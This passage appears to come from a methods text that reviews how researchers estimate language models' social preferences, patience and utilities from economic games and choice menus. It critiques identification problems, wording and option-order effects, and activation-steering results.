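X is the number of tokens the model earns, Y is the number its partner earns, and E is an environmental outcome. The material weight θ_m applies to M, a weighted average of the two players' tokens, and altruism θ_a is the weight on the partner's tokens in that average. The equality weight θ_eq penalises the gap between the two players, or rewards it if θ_eq is negative. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player receives per round, only sets the unit.

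An earlier section showed that choices about dividing money can't separate altruism, envy and guilt in a linear formula. Abels and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a gap counts equally whoever is ahead. If the environment has no weight, guilt is then θ_eq/θ_m + θ_a and envy is θ_eq/θ_m − θ_a. For example, a person with a guilt of 0.6 and an envy of 0.2 must have an altruism of 0.2.

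The weights also need a fixed total, because choices can't separate the scale of utility from choice precision λ (which Abels and colleagues write as β). They therefore require θ_m, θ_env and the absolute value of θ_eq to add up to 1. The choices themselves determine only altruism and two exchange rates: how many tokens a unit of environmental benefit is worth, and how many a one-token change in the gap is worth. Because the total is fixed, raising one weight lowers the others, so some of the correlation between estimated weights comes from this rule and not from the choices.

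Abels and colleagues set the targets by switching each concern on or off and splitting the weight equally among those that were on. In one condition, they told the model to care deeply about its own material well-being and about equality, so each had a target of one half. In others, they told it to prefer larger gaps in payoffs, or to care only about other people's payoffs. The profile with every concern switched off has no numerical target. They also included a control condition with no instruction.

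### Goals, foresight and habit

The models played three games of one to five rounds. In a public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than a token to that player but also benefits the partner. In a collective-risk game, both players may lose some of their money if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold. In a common-pool game, both players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The partner was a script, and the prompt included the rule the script followed.

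Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.75 to the model and 0.75 to the partner. The model loses 0.25 tokens for each one it contributes, so in a single round a model that cares only about tokens should contribute if its altruism is above 0.25. Now suppose there is a second round, in which the partner copies the model's first move. Each token the model contributes in the first round then returns another 0.75 to it in the second. Even a completely selfish model should contribute in the first round if it looks ahead and values a token next round at more than a third of a token now. A generous model and a far-sighted selfish one therefore behave differently only in the last round.

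To allow for such alternatives, Abels and colleagues add a description of how the model chooses. They call the combination the Preference-Behavior Model. The probability of choosing action a is

$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{full}(a) + \omega\,p_{one}(a)\big] + \frac{\varepsilon}{11}$$

Here p_full is a logit rule applied to the total value of an action over all remaining rounds, with a discount factor δ for later ones. The other rule, p_one, uses only the value from the current round. Discounting reduces the weight on later rounds in every decision, whereas ω is the share of decisions in which they have no weight. Both rules include a bonus for repeating the previous action, which becomes a penalty if the model tends to switch. Without this term, an analyst could mistake a habit of contributing 5 tokens for a preference. The lapse rate ε is the share of choices made uniformly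 at random from the 11 possible amounts. Unlike logit errors, lapses are as likely to produce a bad action as a good one.

Each game had 500 scenarios. The models played 100 of them ten times each and the rest once. The scenarios varied the payoffs so that different motives would favour different actions. In some public goods games, for example, contributing helped the partner but harmed the environment.

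Abels and colleagues fitted the full model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest, rotating the held-out quarter until they had predicted every scenario. They compared it with a version whose preferences stayed at the instructed targets while its behavioural terms were free to vary. The full model did significantly better on all six measures of prediction in all three games. The language models therefore departed from their targets in consistent ways, not just through random error. Assuming near-perfect planning instead of estimating the behavioural terms also made predictions worse on most measures.

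Better prediction doesn't prove that the fitted weights match the models' preferences. If the formula omits a motive, the other weights can shift to compensate, much as a wrong error rule assigned Ana's guilt coefficient to Ben in an earlier example. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and behaviour together doesn't guarantee that there is only one way to separate them.

### Instructions and estimated weights

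The table compares some of the targets with the average estimates. The last column comes from fifteen sets of questions, which I discuss below.

| Weight | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Equality | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Equality | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Material payoff | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
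| Material payoff | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material payoff | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Targets and estimates correlated at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 on the questions. These correlations are high largely because many of the targets are extreme. In the games, the estimates barely differ between material weights of a third and a half.

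It isn't clear that an instructed model's weights should match the target weights. An instruction to care strongly about both money and the environment doesn't specify that they matter equally, and a model that weighed them 60 to 40 would be following it well enough. The targets are one reasonable way to turn the instruction into numbers.

That excuse doesn't apply to instructions to care about only one thing. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the common-pool game. Preserving the stock there often benefits both the environment and the player's own income, so the choices may reveal little about which of the two the models were pursuing.

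### From questions to games

The fifteen sets of questions contain 220 menus, including the 39 simple choices that Bruhin and colleagues gave to students in Zurich. Without instructions, all three models had an estimated altruism of about one half on these menus and close to zero in every game. In the single-round example above, the first figure implies contributing all 10 tokens and the second implies contributing none. The environmental weight was also high on the menus and much lower in the games.

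To check whether this difference mattered for behaviour, Abels and colleagues used the estimates from the menus to predict the last round of each game, where planning ahead is irrelevant. All three models earned more for themselves in all three games than the estimates predicted, which poor planning can't explain. Anyone who measured a model's generosity with a standard questionnaire would therefore have misjudged how it plays.

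The reason is less clear, because the menus and the games differed in more than strategic play. On the menus, the other person was a passive recipient and the environmental benefit was a donation to a charity or the retirement of a pollution permit. In the games, the partner followed an announced script and the environmental benefit was measured in abstract units. A model could consistently give weight to a charity but not to points labelled "environment". To test whether strategic play itself makes the difference, an experimenter would have to use the same recipient and cause in both.

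For most weights, estimates from a second game tracked those from the first about as well as the instructed targets did, and sometimes better. Estimates from the menus usually did worse, especially for the material and environmental weights.

Abels and colleagues also used all the values fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. These predictions matched the models' choices at least as often as those of a nearly perfect planner with the instructed preferences, except for Qwen in the common-pool game and for Muse in the public goods game when the values came from the common-pool game. Values fitted in the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for both of the other games.

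This benchmark is rather easy to beat because it assumes almost no mistakes, while the transferred values include habits and planning as well as preferences. A harder test would combine the instructed preferences with the transferred behavioural terms, which would show how much the estimated preferences add.

### Guilt and envy without instructions

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated Fehr and Schmidt's coefficients for uninstructed open models. A model divided a sum of money with another player and kept everything if the other player refused the offer. Most models offered close to half. Cook and colleagues concluded that nearly all of them are more averse to inequality than people typically are.

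Only part of this conclusion follows from the data. In this game, offering a larger share changes utility at a rate of 2β − 1 up to an equal split, where β is guilt. Beyond an equal split, utility falls at a rate of 1 + 2α, where α is envy. (Cook and colleagues use the letters the other way round.) The logit probabilities therefore depend only on

$$\lambda(2\beta-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda(1+2\alpha)$$

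The analyst wants to estimate three parameters (guilt, envy and precision), but only two numbers can be estimated from the choices. For OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the published estimates are equivalent to a guilt of 3.7, an envy of 1.1 and a precision of 2.7. A guilt of 2.1, an envy of 0.3 and a precision of 5.4 would give each offer the same probability as those values do. The study's small standard errors don't reflect this ambiguity, because repeating the same game would never distinguish the two sets of values.

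The result for guilt partly holds. If a model's most likely offer is half, its guilt must be above 0.5 under this formula, and the average human estimate is about 0.33. Cook and colleagues compare the models' guilt with a human figure of 0.42, but that seems to be Nunnari and Pozzi's earlier average for envy. If so, the correct comparison makes the gap larger. The result for envy doesn't hold, because an envy of zero would fit every model equally well. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used games in which the other player receives a quarter of what the model gives, or four times as much. Changing the cost of giving in this way could determine guilt and precision separately.

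The answers also depended heavily on how Cook and colleagues described the game. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% when they asked it to advise Player A, 16% when they addressed it as the player, and 44% when they described the game in the third person and asked it to act as Player A. An adviser might reasonably put the client first, but the difference between 16% and 44% is harder to justify. When they presented the problem as a currency trade, both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) also reports that the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, significantly affects such choices.

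Some models may have misunderstood which game they were playing. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, defended an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of that size. Acceptance affects the proposer's payoff in the ultimatum game, but here a refusal would have cost the model nothing. A mistaken belief about the rules would then look like guilt in the estimates, as it did for the selfish proposers in Manski's example.

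Describing a person had much less effect than stating a preference. Cook and colleagues gave the models 60 fictional identities, with details such as age, job and city. Differences between these identities explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but at most 6% for the other six models. A designer who wants a model to represent Ana therefore can't rely on a description of her life to convey how much she dislikes inequality.

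### Discount factors that no person would have

Cook and colleagues also estimated patience from a job search. Each day, an unemployed worker receives benefits and a wage offer, and can take the job permanently or wait for a better one. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage. The analyst finds the lowest wage that a model accepts and calculates the discount factor that would make it optimal to accept that wage and reject anything lower.

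The average discount factors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 per day. At a factor of 0.5, a dollar received in a week is worth less than a cent today. For a given model and wording, the estimates typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 across scenarios. Describing the problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's estimate by 0.46 and lowered Phi 4's by 0.38.

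I doubt that these numbers measure impatience. The calculation assumes that the model finds the best policy for a fairly hard problem, but nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below their benefits, which no discount factor can justify. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), models chose between money now and money later, which doesn't require solving a search problem, and they also discounted the future more than people do.

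### Option order and wording

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated utilities without assuming particular motives. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and fitted an average utility and an amount of noise for each outcome. Larger models were more consistent. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A single ranking therefore describes many of their choices, but a model that correctly judged which of two cities is bigger would also produce a consistent ranking.

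They then calculated exchange rates between outcomes and reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They assumed that N lives have a utility of a × ln(N) + b. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. A rate of ten to one requires d to be 2.3 if a is 1, but only 0.23 if a is 0.1. The same rate could therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it slightly favours one country and hardly responds to the number of lives.

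The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. Some models choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues average the results from both orders, so that always choosing "A" counts as a 50–50 split between the outcomes. They argue that models choose this way to express indifference. Averaging did make the fitted utilities predict choices better.

But a strong habit can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model's log odds of choosing X over Y are 1, so it would choose X 73% of the time, and a habit adds 4 to the log odds of whichever option comes first. It then chooses X 99% of the time when X is first and 5% when X is second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference. Averaging the log odds instead of the percentages would recover the correct value of 1.

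*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines how models judge texts. Across 27 runs, the share of choices that went to the first option ranged from 11% to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to favour its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less than those of other models. Among pairs where it chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own by 2 points.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they changed the language, phrasing or option labels. This suggests that the overall ranking is stable, but it is weaker evidence about close comparisons, because outcomes as different as saving a child and receiving a parrot will keep the correlation high even if many similar outcomes change places. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested every pair in four data sets under four wordings and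 both orders, and found that assuming several rankings predicts a model's choices better than assuming one.

Wording can also have an effect that choices don't show. In one task in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, whether the question described the outcomes as gains or losses, but the probabilities it returned with its answers changed strongly with the framing.

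### What unlimited repetition can fix

Repetition solves some of the problems that make human coefficients unreliable. The simulated Ana could get almost any guilt coefficient by chance because she answered only 40 questions, but a model can answer 40,000. Each conversation starts afresh, so the model doesn't get tired or bored, and it can't give consistent answers just because it remembers earlier ones. The experimenter can also try many more menus than a person would tolerate.

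Collecting more answers to one prompt reduces only the uncertainty about that prompt. If a change of wording typically moves a coefficient by 0.2, an estimate from one wording could easily be off by 0.2 however many times the experimenter repeats the question. Using 16 independently written wordings would reduce this error to about 0.05. Abels and colleagues used one wording per instruction and one description per game, and note that this leaves the effect of wording untested.

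The choice precision λ also means something different for a model. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. If a model answers with a single word, doubling the temperature halves the log odds between the two answers and so halves the estimated λ. The estimate therefore partly reflects the temperature the experimenter chose, so comparing it with a person's λ makes little sense.

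The high correlations between games don't show that models have steadier preferences than people. Abels and colleagues compared instructions as different as caring only about oneself and caring only about others, and such wide differences raise a correlation even if the errors stay the same.

Telling the model its partner's rule removes much of the uncertainty about the model's beliefs, which experimenters can rarely reduce as fully with people. The model may still not use the rule when it chooses, and the method wouldn't work with a partner whose behaviour nobody can announce in advance. No number of choices can show whether a model has unusual goals or pursues ordinary ones badly, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

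Experimenters can, however, intervene inside a model in ways they can't with a person. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* describes a direction in a model's internal activity that the researchers derived from the dictator game. Pushing the activity one way along this direction raised the average investment in a trust game from 16% of the model's money to 43%, and pushing it the other way lowered the average to 3%. The intervention also changed behaviour in public goods and ultimatum games, so the model seems to use something in common across these tasks. But an investor in a trust game may send more money out of generosity or because they expect more back. To tell which the intervention changed, the experimenter would also have to ask the model how much it expects the other player to return.
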